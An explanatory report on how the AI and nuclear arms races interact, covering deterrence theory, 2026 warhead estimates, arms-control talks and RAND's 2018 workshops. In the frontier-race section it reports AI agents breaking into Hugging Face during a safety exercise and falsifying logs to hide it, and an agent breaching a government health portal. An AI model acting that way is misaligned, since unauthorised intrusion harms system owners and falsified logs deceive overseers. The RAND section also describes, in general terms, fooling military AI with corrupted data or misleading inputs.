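# The AI and nuclear arms races: how they are linked, who warned of it, and how the risks compare

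## The two arms races and the ideas needed to compare them

Largely the same states are running the artificial intelligence (AI) and nuclear arms races at the same time. Nine states own nuclear weapons, and all nine strengthened their arsenals in 2025, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026). Three of them, the United States, Russia and China, are also hurrying to build AI into their armed forces, while companies and governments compete to produce the most capable AI systems of any kind. A growing number of people think the two races make each other more dangerous. Among them is Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group, who argues in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that it is no longer possible to understand or govern the two dangers separately. Sceptics answer that whether a nuclear war happens still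 depends on political disputes and the missiles themselves. Some of them expect AI to make deterrence more stable by giving leaders better warning and more accurate information.

An arms race is a competition in which rival states each add to their forces because the other does. Two neighbours who replace their old aircraft in the same decade are not racing if each would have bought the new ones anyway. A nuclear arms race can take place without an increase in the number of warheads, because states can also compete through modernisation, which means replacing or improving warheads, delivery systems and command systems. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* describes a "qualitative" nuclear arms race already under way, with China as the state that is also enlarging its arsenal.

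### Two different AI races

"The AI race" can mean two things. One is the military AI race, in which armed forces compete to field AI for sensing, targeting, planning and autonomous weapons. The resulting systems are often narrow. Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017, used machine learning to pick out people and objects in drone video, and a program like that may be useless for anything else. Much of the attraction is speed. The Pentagon uses the term "decision advantage" to mean that a commander takes in more information than the enemy and acts on it sooner.

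The frontier AI race is the competition between companies and states to build the most capable general AI systems first. A single such system can write software, summarise intelligence reports and draft legal advice. The race could eventually lead to superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Because most of the competitors are private firms, people disagree about whether to call it an "arms race".

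The two races overlap, since armed forces buy from the firms at the frontier, but arguments about nuclear danger differ in which race they depend on. The worry that AI will find hidden submarines and mobile missiles depends only on the military race, and would remain even if progress in general AI stopped. Much the same is true of worries about AI in early-warning systems and about autonomous conventional weapons that stray into nuclear bases. Worries about cyberattacks on nuclear forces, and about language models that advise officials in a crisis, depend on both races, because the danger comes from military use of skills developed in frontier systems. The fear that one state will reach superintelligence first and so cancel its rival's nuclear deterrent depends almost entirely on the frontier race.

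### Deterrence and the second strike

Nuclear deterrence works through the threat of retaliation. A government refrains from attacking because it expects retaliation to harm it more than the attack could benefit it. The threat is weak if the attack would destroy the weapons needed to retaliate, so deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. States protect this capability by hardening missile silos, moving launchers on trucks and, most reliably, hiding missiles in submarines.

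Counterforce is an attack aimed at an opponent's nuclear forces rather than its cities. The economist Thomas Schelling, who did much to work out the logic of deterrence, argued that weapons built for counterforce are worse for stability than weapons that can only destroy cities, even though counterforce is in one sense more humane. Weapons that can destroy missiles give an advantage to whoever fires first, while weapons that can only destroy cities give neither side a reason to hurry, because they leave the other side's missiles intact.

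A state that fears losing its silo-based missiles in an attack has an easy remedy in launch on warning, which means launching a retaliatory strike after its sensors detect an attack but before that attack lands. This saves the missiles from destruction, but the government must act on a warning that could be false. SIPRI estimates that between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads were on high operational alert at the start of 2026, which gives some idea of how many weapons crews could fire that quickly.

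In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished land-based missiles from submarine missiles. Land-based missiles can hit cities in retaliation or other land-based missiles in a first strike, so each side has to worry about every missile the other adds. Submarine missiles are not used to attack submarines, so if both sides relied on them, neither would have to build more because the other did. Jervis also thought submarine missiles were too inaccurate to hit many military targets, but they have since become far more precise. The rest of his reasoning holds, and it bears directly on AI, because a state that wants to disarm a submarine fleet must first find it, which depends on sensors and the software that interprets their data.

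Jervis also gave the objection that governments may treat the number of missiles as a sign of resolve, even when their own ability to retaliate is safe. Another objection he gave is that a state with many spare weapons could fight a slow, limited nuclear war that a state with fewer could not match. If either objection is right, hidden submarines alone will not end the competition.

### Two kinds of strategic stability

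Strategic stability is a condition in which no side gains by striking first in a crisis or by building more weapons. The first part of this condition is called crisis stability. A crisis is unstable when each government fears that the other is about to fire and concludes that waiting is riskier than striking, even though neither wanted a war. A frightened government might fire only one or two weapons to scare its opponent into backing down. A state with no prospect of disarming its rival is more likely to do this than to launch everything it has.

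Arms-race stability concerns the same fear over a longer period. Fear of a first strike can lead a government to fire within minutes or days, or to raise its alert level within hours or days by dispersing bombers and sending submarines to sea. Over years, it leads the government to build a bigger or better arsenal. A weapon can therefore weaken one kind of stability without weakening the other. For example, a state that responds to a threat by building more submarines adds to the arms race but may make the next crisis calmer.

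Specialists have never agreed on a definition of strategic stability, and some doubt that states pursue it. The essay *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* examines Schelling's own record. In July 1961, with West Berlin under Soviet threat, he sent President Kennedy a memo that advised planning for "a war of nerve, of demonstration, and of bargaining", including nuclear detonations meant as signals. At about the same time, he was co-writing a book in favour of mutual vulnerability, the condition in which neither side can escape retaliation. The two positions conflict because the United States had promised to defend distant allies against larger armies, and a state that accepts its own vulnerability has trouble making such a promise believable. That is one reason governments that praise stability keep paying for counterforce weapons, and it suggests they will want AI that makes those weapons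 more effective.

### How a shield can threaten a neighbour

The security dilemma is the problem that many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Jervis observed that householders rarely face it, because putting bars on a window doesn't endanger the neighbors. Between nuclear powers, even a missile shield can create the dilemma, because it can weaken the other side's ability to retaliate.

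Suppose two rivals, A and B, each have 200 missiles (the numbers are invented). A surprise attack by A would destroy 180 of B's missiles, and B would fire the remaining 20 at A's cities. A will not accept that damage, so it does not attack. Now A buys purely defensive interceptors that can stop 20 missiles. They would do little against a full attack by B, since 180 missiles would still get through. But if A struck first, they might stop all 20 of B's remaining missiles and so take away B's second strike.

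A line of arithmetic shows what B must do about it. Write N for the number of B's missiles, s for the share that survives an attack and d for the number that A's defences can stop. The number that gets through is

R = sN − d

At the start this was 0.1 × 200 − 0, or 20. With d at 20, B needs 400 missiles to get the same 20 through, provided that A could still destroy nine in ten of the larger force. A's 20 interceptors have therefore given B a reason to build 200 more missiles. Better sensors can have the same effect. If A had bought no interceptors but had learned to find B's launchers, so that s fell from 0.1 to 0.05, B would again need 400. B has other choices, and some are better. It could raise s by putting missiles to sea. It could also raise s by adopting launch on warning, which costs almost nothing to adopt, but a false warning could then lead B to launch by mistake.

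Jervis summarised the reversal: "In the context of deterrence, offensive weapons are those that provide defense." This thinking lay behind the 1972 treaty in which Washington and Moscow limited missile defences. It also explains why some arms controllers opposed interceptors around cities but welcomed them around missile fields, where they protect the power to retaliate. Golden Dome, the Trump administration's planned missile shield, has revived the argument. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) expects it to give little real protection while provoking others to build more offensive weapons.

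The problem persists even when A has good intentions, because A cannot bind its future leaders and B knows it. It can ease if a state would lose little by holding back while the other arms. Jervis used two games to show this. In the Stag Hunt, both players like joint restraint best, and each arms only from fear that the other will. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each would rather arm while the other disarms, so in a single round each has reason to arm even if it fully trusts the other to disarm. In both games, restraint becomes harder when a player stands to lose more by holding back alone. Advocates of the American hydrogen bomb held that letting the Soviet Union get it first meant near-certain catastrophe, while opponents thought the United States had enough margin to wait and see. Donald Trump took the advocates' line on AI in July 2026: "Whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period,"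 as quoted in the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026).

### From sensor to order

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, links and procedures through which states order the use of nuclear weapons or hold them back. It has to meet two conflicting requirements: weapons must fire when the leader orders it, even after an attack, and must never fire otherwise.

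In a nuclear command system, satellites detect the heat of a missile launch, and ground radars later track the missile. Officers and computers at a warning centre assess whether the signals are real, how large the attack is and where it is heading. The officers report to the political leader, who decides how to respond after advisers set out the options. Communications systems then carry a coded order to crews in silos, submarines and aircraft, who check that it is authentic and carry it out. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a nearby submarine can take far less. Under launch on warning, every step up to firing the missiles has to fit into that time.

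AI can be used at any link. Nearly all public debate is about the leader's decision. The accepted rule there is "human in the loop", meaning that a person must take any decision to use nuclear weapons. Kimball thinks the rule is necessary but insufficient, because states haven't agreed on what it means or how to check it. A leader would also satisfy the rule by choosing from a list that software drew up, in response to a warning that software rated as credible. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or other evidence, makes that choice a weaker safeguard than it looks, though a system that caught errors tired officers miss would strengthen it.

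Threats to the chain can also come from outside it. Entanglement is the sharing of sensors, bases, weapons or communications between nuclear and conventional forces, so that an attack on one also hits the other. During the fighting in May 2025, India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear roles, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). Both governments then took steps to avoid escalation, so the case shows that such a strike can easily happen but need not lead to nuclear use.

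### Warheads can be counted, AI cannot

A nuclear warhead is a physical object with one use. It contains highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which takes years and large industrial plants to produce. Inspectors can look at a missile and count the warheads it carries, as American and Russian teams did under New START, the treaty that capped both countries' deployed strategic warheads until it expired in February 2026. SIPRI's world total of 12,187 warheads is an estimate, despite its apparent precision, and governments are becoming more secretive. Still, outsiders can say with some confidence that China has several hundred warheads and not several thousand.

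AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity or the computer than to a bomb. In *Converging Risks*, the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that began among the builders of the first atomic bombs, describes it as a capability entering biology, cyber operations, nuclear stability and military decision-making all at once. Software that finds damaged crops in satellite images can be trained on other data to look for missile launchers. Anyone who holds a model's files can copy them at almost no cost, and an update can change what a weapon does without changing how it looks. Chips and data centres can be counted, but counting them does not reveal what they are computing.

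Jervis argued that the security dilemma is less severe when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. AI makes the dilemma worse because a rival often cannot tell from outside whether an AI system guards a state's own submarines or tracks someone else's, so the rival has to plan for the worse case.

### Three claims that people run together

Warnings about AI and nuclear weapons usually contain at least one of three claims, and evidence for one often does not support the others.

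- **AI raises the risk of nuclear war.** This is a claim about crises. It could be true if no state ever built another warhead, because a false warning or a hasty decision needs only the weapons that already exist. To support it, someone has to show how AI makes first use more likely at some link in the chain, and that the effect outweighs whatever AI does to prevent mistakes.
- **AI causes states to build more nuclear weapons.** This is a claim about purchases, and the test is whether governments ordered weapons because of AI and would not have done so without it. Other explanations are at hand: SIPRI reports that American advocates of a larger deployed force point to China's new deployments. The Global Challenges Foundation (2025) does trace a change in policy to new technology, but the change is that some states have widened the circumstances in which they might use nuclear weapons. That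 is a matter of doctrine and not of numbers, and AI is only one of the technologies involved.
- **The AI race is itself as dangerous as the nuclear one.** This needs no link between the two at all. AI could bring about a global catastrophe, an event that kills or ruins people on a worldwide scale, without touching a single missile.

AI could affect the size of arsenals and the chance of war in opposite ways. If fear of AI sensors led a state to build a larger fleet of submarines, AI would have enlarged its arsenal but perhaps lowered the chance of war. The races make *each other* more dangerous only if nuclear rivalry also makes AI more dangerous. It might do so if states that fear a sudden nuclear attack adopt AI for warning and command before they have tested it properly.

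The claim that the two races are equally dangerous is the hardest to pin down. *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), a signed declaration published by The Elders, refers to "an equally dangerous AI race" but gives no measure for comparing the two. An earlier statement, signed by hundreds of AI researchers and executives in May 2023, made the weaker claim that the risk of extinction from AI is a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Two dangers can both deserve priority without being equally likely or equally bad. *Today's AI Threat*, an article from CISAC, Stanford University's centre for international security, objects to the comparison itself. Nuclear weapons do their worst suddenly and all at once, and the article argues that picturing AI in the same way is misleadingly simple and risks reviving the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the worst moments of the nuclear arms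 race.

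## The nuclear and AI build-ups at the end of 2026

At the start of 2026 the world had slightly fewer nuclear warheads than a year earlier, but more of them were usable. The total is falling only because Russia and the United States are still dismantling retired weapons. The estimates below come from *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook. Deployed warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational forces. The usable stockpile also includes warheads in storage, which crews would have to prepare before use, and the total also includes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

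| Country | Deployed, Jan 2026 | Usable stockpile, Jan 2025 | Usable stockpile, Jan 2026 | Total, Jan 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,309 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 600 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 290 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 | 225 | 225 |
| India | 12 | 180 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 170 | 170 |
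| Israel | 0 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 0 | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| World | 4,012 | 9,614 | 9,745 | 12,187 |

### How much of the growth is new weapons

The estimated usable stockpile grew by 131 warheads in a year. Russia accounts for 91 of them, mostly because Kristensen and Korda revised their estimate of its shorter-range weapons. China added about 20 warheads, and India and North Korea about 10 each, so the real net increase was probably closer to 40 than to 131. The estimated number of deployed warheads rose by 100, again mainly because of the Russian revision.

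The fall in the world total needs a similar correction. Russia and the United States together cut their stocks of retired warheads by 265, but the world total fell by only 54, partly because the 2026 column includes 80 old French submarine warheads that the 2025 column leaves out. Without those warheads, the total would have fallen by 134.

*Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), the Federation of American Scientists' running count, gives the same totals. So does the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, an annual report from the charity Norwegian People's Aid. The Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) reports that the usable stockpile rose for the ninth year running. According to L'Orient Today's *monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons*, the Monitor puts that rise at 141 and the overall fall at 144, figures that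 differ from the others because it starts from different estimates for 2025. The Federation contributes to all three counts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command told Congress that Russia had about 4,600 warheads and China more than 600. The Chinese figure matches Kristensen and Korda's estimate, but the Russian one is 200 higher than theirs, a gap larger than the estimated growth in the world's warheads in a year. The direction of the trend is fairly certain, but nobody outside the governments concerned knows its exact size.

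The world's warhead total has fallen a great deal since its peak of about 70,300 in 1986, with most of the reduction in the 1990s. Dismantling has since slowed. The United States took apart only 184 warheads in 2020, and Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia dismantles between 50 and 200 a year. Kristensen and Korda think countries may soon add new warheads to their stockpiles faster than they dismantle old ones, which would make the world total rise.

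### Replacing the old weapons

The United States is replacing its land-based missiles, missile submarines and bombers at the same time. The Sentinel, its new intercontinental missile, is at least four years late and will cost about 81 per cent more than originally projected. The Minuteman III, which the air force meant to retire in the mid-2030s, will have to serve until at least 2050. The first of the new Columbia-class submarines is about 17 months late, so the navy plans to extend the life of up to five old ones. SIPRI expects Golden Dome, which is estimated to cost $1.2 trillion, to add to the strain.

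Russia is nearer the end of its programme but has had more trouble with its most ambitious weapons. Its heavy Sarmat missile is more than eight years behind schedule, and most of its test launches have failed, including one in 2025 that badly damaged the launch site. Kristensen and Korda blame Western sanctions, poor work by industry and the demands of the war in Ukraine. In October 2025 Russia claimed that the Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, had flown 14,000 kilometres, but it is probably several years from service. The Oreshnik, a medium-range missile that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, is further along. Russia has fired it at Ukraine with conventional warheads and has begun building a base for it in Belarus.

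Some of this spending would happen without any rival, because missiles and submarines wear out. Kristensen and Korda list ageing among the causes of modernisation, along with the wish for new capabilities, lobbying by companies and the lack of treaties. They think the most important cause may be that every nuclear state wants to protect its second-strike capability against improvements in its opponents' weapons and defences. That motive fits the definition of an arms race. They do not name AI as a cause, although better sensors could count among the improvements that states fear.

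Competition is easiest to see in missiles that carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target. The five oldest nuclear powers have had them for years. India tested one in March 2024, and Pakistan and North Korea are developing them. One such missile can threaten up to ten silos, so an attacker may destroy ten missiles with one. This gives the defender a strong reason to fire early in a crisis, which is the danger Schelling saw in counterforce weapons.

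### China's growth

China is enlarging its arsenal faster than any other country, according to SIPRI. The Straits Times' *Trump says nuclear arms limits with China, Russia will be very hard* gives an estimate of about 410 warheads for 2023, against 620 at the start of 2026, and a Pentagon projection of more than 1,000 by 2030. To reach 1,000, China would have to add 76 warheads a year if the deadline is the end of 2030, or 95 a year if it is the start. It added an average of about 70 a year after 2023, but only 20 in 2025, so the projection is plausible only if production speeds up again. The arsenal's growth will depend largely on how many silos China builds, how many warheads it puts on each missile and how much fissile material it makes. Even with 1,000 warheads, it would have only about a quarter as many as Russia or the United States has in its usable stockpile.

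China has added launchers faster than warheads. Kristensen and Korda estimate that it has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia. It has dug three large silo fields in the north and is finishing 30 more silos in the eastern mountains. It is unclear how many of the northern silos hold missiles. The Pentagon puts the number at "more than 100", while SIPRI, in its press release, puts it in the hundreds. No public evidence shows that these missiles carry nuclear warheads. China probably keeps all its warheads in storage except for perhaps 34 with submarines and mobile units.

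The Pentagon also believes that China is moving towards launch on warning. It reports that Chinese satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre in three to four minutes. Ground radars could then confirm the alert before leaders ordered a counterstrike. Beijing maintains that it keeps the smallest force its security requires, and in a white paper of November 2025 it repeated its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. The two accounts can both be true, because silos and early warning protect a force against a first strike, as Kristensen and Korda acknowledge. But American planners have to allow for other uses of several hundred new silos.

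### The smaller arsenals

In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron ordered an increase in the number of French warheads and ended the practice of publishing the total. He gave no new figure, so the estimate of 290 will go out of date and become harder to check. France also plans two more squadrons of nuclear-capable aircraft by 2035.

Britain stopped publishing its warhead numbers in 2021, when it raised the ceiling on its stockpile from 225 to 260. It is buying 12 American F-35A aircraft that can carry American nuclear bombs, which would give the Royal Air Force a nuclear role for the first time since 1998. In July 2025 Britain and France agreed for the first time that they could coordinate their nuclear forces. Doubts about American protection under Trump were a major reason.

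India builds more of its new missiles with China in mind, though Pakistan still shapes much of its planning. India once kept all its warheads in storage, but it may now send a submarine on occasional patrols with a dozen aboard. Pakistan's stockpile appears steady at about 170 warheads, but the country is producing more fissile material. North Korea has perhaps 60 assembled warheads and enough material for at least 90. Israel, which does not admit to having nuclear weapons, is building something large at its reactor site near Dimona, possibly a new reactor to make plutonium.

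### After New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers (Outlook India, *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together*, 2026). Since it expired in February 2026, no treaty has limited the two largest arsenals. Russia has offered to keep to the limits for as long as the United States does. Lewis (2026) writes in *The 700 Club* that Washington never formally answered, and he thinks the silence offended Moscow more than a refusal would have.

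The end of the cap matters because both countries can deploy many more warheads without building any. Each American land-based missile now carries one warhead, and about 400 more for those missiles are in storage. The submarine force has about 970 warheads deployed and 925 in reserve. By Kristensen and Korda's figures, loading all the reserves would raise the number of warheads on American missiles from about 1,370 to 2,695, almost double, and the number on Russian missiles from about 1,596 to 2,020, an increase of roughly a quarter. These are upper limits, since each navy always has some submarines in dock. Still, the United States could add about three times as many warheads as Russia, which helps to explain why Moscow wants to keep the old limits. Neither Joe Biden nor Trump, in the first year of his second term, ordered such an increase.

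Wider diplomacy has done little to fill the gap. The 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty closed on 22 May without an agreed final document, the third in a row to fail in this way. Under the treaty, most states agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for the nuclear powers' promise to work towards disarmament, and each failed conference makes that promise harder to believe.

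On 19 November, Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation. They also declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out that the statement contains no steps towards limits. The five oldest nuclear powers used the same words in January 2022, shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so the declaration alone deserves little weight. A more interesting sign was that Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the other two must make deep cuts before it will negotiate.

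On his flight home, Trump himself said limits would be "very hard" to achieve, because no leader with 4,000 weapons wants to give up half. Lewis, an arms control analyst, proposes a limit that would require no cuts. Each of the three countries would pledge to stay at or below 700 deployed missiles and bombers, the old treaty's figure. When Washington and Moscow last exchanged figures, in September 2022, they reported 659 and 540. Lewis puts China at about 492, or 642 if it loaded every launcher. Satellites could do most of the checking.

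Lewis concedes that such a pledge limits launchers but not warheads. China would also have little room to spare, because if it loaded every silo, five more submarines of the present type would take it past 700. Kommersant's *Три в уме* reports that Moscow has repeatedly asked for British and French weapons to count in any wider agreement, and that both governments refuse because their arsenals are so much smaller.

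A more modest step would be for the United States, Russia and China to announce missile launches in advance. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* notes that Russia has agreements to do this with both of the others, but the United States and China have none with each other. China still warned the United States before firing ballistic missiles into the Pacific in 2024 and 2026, so it seems to see some value in notification even though it refuses to make it mandatory.

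### What outsiders know about military AI

Nobody can draw up a table of military AI like the one for warheads. Spending is hard to trace even in the United States, where the budget for an aircraft or a satellite may include software that sorts radar signals. Adding up the budget lines labelled "AI" or "autonomy" therefore gives too low a figure. China and Russia publish far less about their defence budgets and provide no comparable breakdown, so any total for their military AI spending is an outsider's estimate.

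Official strategies are better evidence of what governments intend than of what their armed forces can do, because governments set such goals partly to impress rivals and win funding. Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. China's national AI plan of the same year set the goal of leading the world in the technology by 2030, and China's 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent warfare" as on the horizon. In August 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones and other craft within two years.

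Slightly more is known about AI in nuclear forces. Despite the secrecy around NC3 systems, Kristensen and Korda write that AI now contributes to many of them. It appears to be used mainly for support work, such as predicting equipment failures, running training simulators and monitoring forces. They do not think it has a large part in choosing targets, advising leaders in a crisis or authorising a launch, but they present this as an assumption, and a government that had gone further would have good reason to hide it.

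### The frontier race and the US-China talks

The United States leads the frontier AI race, but Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former American security official, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that such close competition complicates any talks on cooperation.

The same article describes two security breaches by AI systems in 2026. Nearly 700 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. The agents ran on OpenAI's models and falsified logs to try to hide what they had done. Australia later announced that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

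OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face attack with a two-week pause in the training runs that prepare its latest models for release. The pause did not oblige competitors in the United States or China to slow down, and OpenAI could end it whenever it chose.

Governments began to talk at about the same time. American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive, a usual description in Chinese state media. When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except in their name for the technology. The White House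 text uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI in general, while the Chinese text uses "AI". China's foreign ministry was willing to respect the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The agreement therefore covers ordinary AI incidents as well as any future system far beyond human ability.

The channel will need much work before it is useful. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. An AI agent gaining access to the other country's computers without permission would probably require notification. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said that news of any incident affecting nuclear command should reach both leaders quickly.

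The next exchange was due in November. On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announcing that the dialogue had begun. Before leaving for China, Bessent said the two sides would take it further in Shenzhen. He wanted them to share methods for testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and set up a direct line for serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. None of these aims would limit how capable a system either country builds. McGuire suspects that the September agreement is already close to the most the US-China relationship allows, though he thinks talking could still build some confidence.

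| | Nuclear build-up | AI build-up |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | Nine states; Russia and the United States hold about 86 per cent of all warheads | Private companies and armed forces; the United States leads, with China close behind |
| Spending | State budgets; the American Sentinel missile is about 81 per cent over its first projection | Company investment and scattered defence budget lines; only estimates for Chinese and Russian military AI |
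| What can be counted | Silos, submarines and bombers, by satellite; warheads only by estimate | Chips and data centres, but not what they are computing |
| Limits in force | No treaty cap on American or Russian forces since February 2026; a conditional Russian pledge to keep the old limits | No treaty cap on how capable AI systems may become; companies can pause by choice, as OpenAI did for two weeks |
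| Talks | A three-way dialogue on nuclear risks, agreed in November 2026 | A US-China dialogue and incident channel, agreed in September 2026 |

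## Expert reports on AI and nuclear war, 1980s to 2022

Computer scientists began to warn about software in nuclear systems in the 1980s, when the United States started two large programmes that relied on software nobody had yet written. The Strategic Defense Initiative, which Ronald Reagan announced in 1983, was meant to shoot down Soviet missiles in flight. The Strategic Computing Initiative was a ten-year, $1 billion attempt to develop machine intelligence for the armed forces. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, an American campaign group, opposed both. Its members argued that nobody could test a missile shield's software under real conditions before a nuclear war.

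Alan Borning, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, examined the same problem in nuclear command and warning systems. He asked whether their computers "can fulfil their intended roles", as Maas, Matteucci and Cooke recall in a 2022 chapter on military AI. He worried most about launch on warning. The Soviet spacecraft engineer Boris Raushenbakh wrote that "total computerization of any battle system is fraught with grave danger."

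Neither government went as far as these critics feared. Washington gave up the original missile shield in 1993 without building it. Moscow considered a system that would launch its surviving missiles automatically if the leadership stopped responding, but settled on a version, Perimeter, that kept a few human operators. The critics' objection about testing still applies. Nobody has ever fought a nuclear exchange, so there are no real data to train or check a program meant to help in one.

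### Three workshops at RAND

The report that later writers cite most is *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018), published by RAND, an American research institute that had done much of the early work on nuclear strategy. Edward Geist, a historian who specialises in nuclear security, and Andrew Lohn, an engineer, looked ahead to 2040. They drew mainly on three workshops that RAND held in May and June 2017.

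The first, in Santa Monica, had 16 participants, many of them RAND's own researchers. They worked through four imagined futures. In one, New START collapsed and Russia gained a significant lead in strategic weapons by the early 2030s. In another, China drew level with Russia and the United States. The participants then looked for uses of AI that might appeal to governments in those situations.

The second workshop, in San Francisco, had 19 participants: seven from AI, five from national security, three from both fields and four from neither. The third, near Washington, had 15, including people from the army, the Pentagon and the State Department. Geist and Lohn name none of the participants, because the meetings followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

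Participants seemed to agree that advanced AI could badly weaken strategic stability, but they disagreed about how and why. Geist and Lohn sort their views into three camps:

- **Complacents**, mostly technologists, thought that the tasks most likely to upset the nuclear balance were too hard for AI, even by 2040. A program that hunted for missile launchers, for example, would have too little data and too many decoys to deal with.
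- **Alarmists** thought AI would make nuclear forces vulnerable, or that officials would trust it with decisions it could not handle. Some had personal experience of earlier attempts to write such programs, and the poor results had unsettled them.
- **Subversionists** concentrated on how easily an enemy can fool an AI system by hacking it, corrupting its training data or feeding it misleading inputs.

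Two groups argued for these views in San Francisco. One, mostly nuclear experts, concluded that AI could find and track the weapons a state keeps for retaliation. The other, which included a prominent expert on programs that generate realistic fakes, replied that the weapons' owner could use the same techniques to hide them. If so, these techniques could reassure a nervous government that it could still retaliate after an attack. But a government that believed it could fool its enemy's warning system might decide that it could attack without being hit back.

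The Alarmists argued that even if the Complacents were right about the technology, a rival could behave dangerously just because it thought it might lose its second-strike capability. Geist and Lohn adopt this argument and add that a system that almost works could be more dangerous than one that works fully. They illustrate it with the paper's only calculation, which comes from an unpublished RAND model of attacks on mobile missile launchers. Even with good tracking, an attacker would need several large warheads for each launcher, or weapons based only a few minutes' flight away. Geist and Lohn therefore suggest agreements to keep such weapons at a distance, which would be much easier to verify than a limit on software.

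Their other main case is an AI adviser with no connection to the missiles. They thought it reasonable to expect that by 2040 such a system could help with at least some decisions about escalation, and that commanders who had seen it win war games would trust it at least as much as a human adviser. Some participants were sure that no leader would let a computer influence a decision about nuclear war, while others could easily imagine it. The disagreement seemed to be generational.

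An AI adviser that had proven reliable might reduce human error. Geist and Lohn consider sharing its algorithm with the enemy, so that each side would know what the other would treat as a reason to escalate. They acknowledge that an enemy who knew the threshold could take aggressive steps that stop just short of it.

Participants also agreed that the most dangerous time would come just after AI made something new possible, before anyone understood its faults. After that the risk should fall, and AI could eventually help. Better intelligence might make surprise attacks harder to prepare and let countries reassure their allies with fewer weapons, which would also reassure their enemies. But this would require all the rivals to have equally good systems, well-founded confidence in them and no aggressive plans. These conditions are demanding, and if no rival had aggressive plans, there would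 be little to fear from nuclear weapons anyway.

Geist and Lohn give correspondingly general advice. They want diplomats, military officers and engineers from rival states to start talking early, and all nuclear powers to help build institutions that limit the risk. Most people at the third workshop doubted that arms control could apply to AI itself, and many thought such control would require extreme measures such as interning AI researchers.

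Coverage of the paper made it sound more certain than it was. The headline of Browne's report, *AI could lead to a nuclear war by 2040, US think-tank warns*, makes 2040 read almost like a forecast date. But 2040 was only the end of the period Geist and Lohn studied, and they wrote that nobody could predict which of their scenarios, if any, would happen. The World Economic Forum's *How AI could increase the risk of nuclear war* also describes three groups of experts, but it replaces the Subversionists with people who hope that AI will one day prevent nuclear war. It mentions the Subversionists' point only as a reason to doubt that the technology will be ready.

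### How RAND's expectations have fared

The period Geist and Lohn considered has 14 years left, but some of their expectations can already be compared with events. New START has ended, but Russia has gained no great lead and China remains far from parity. AI has not stalled or levelled off, though a few participants thought it might. Geist and Lohn cited the computer game StarCraft as a much harder test for AI than the board game Go, and in 2019 a program from the AI company DeepMind reached StarCraft's top rank.

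The experts were less successful in predicting what AI advisers would be like. They pictured systems that officials would trust because they had won war games, but officials can now ask a language model about a nuclear crisis even if no one has tested it on such questions.

Some of the AI researchers in San Francisco thought that computer hardware might become the main limit on AI, and that the small number of factories making advanced chips might allow some form of control. Many participants doubted this idea, but it has since gained more support than expected. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and finds that several proposals treat the chip supply much as arms controllers treat uranium and plutonium.

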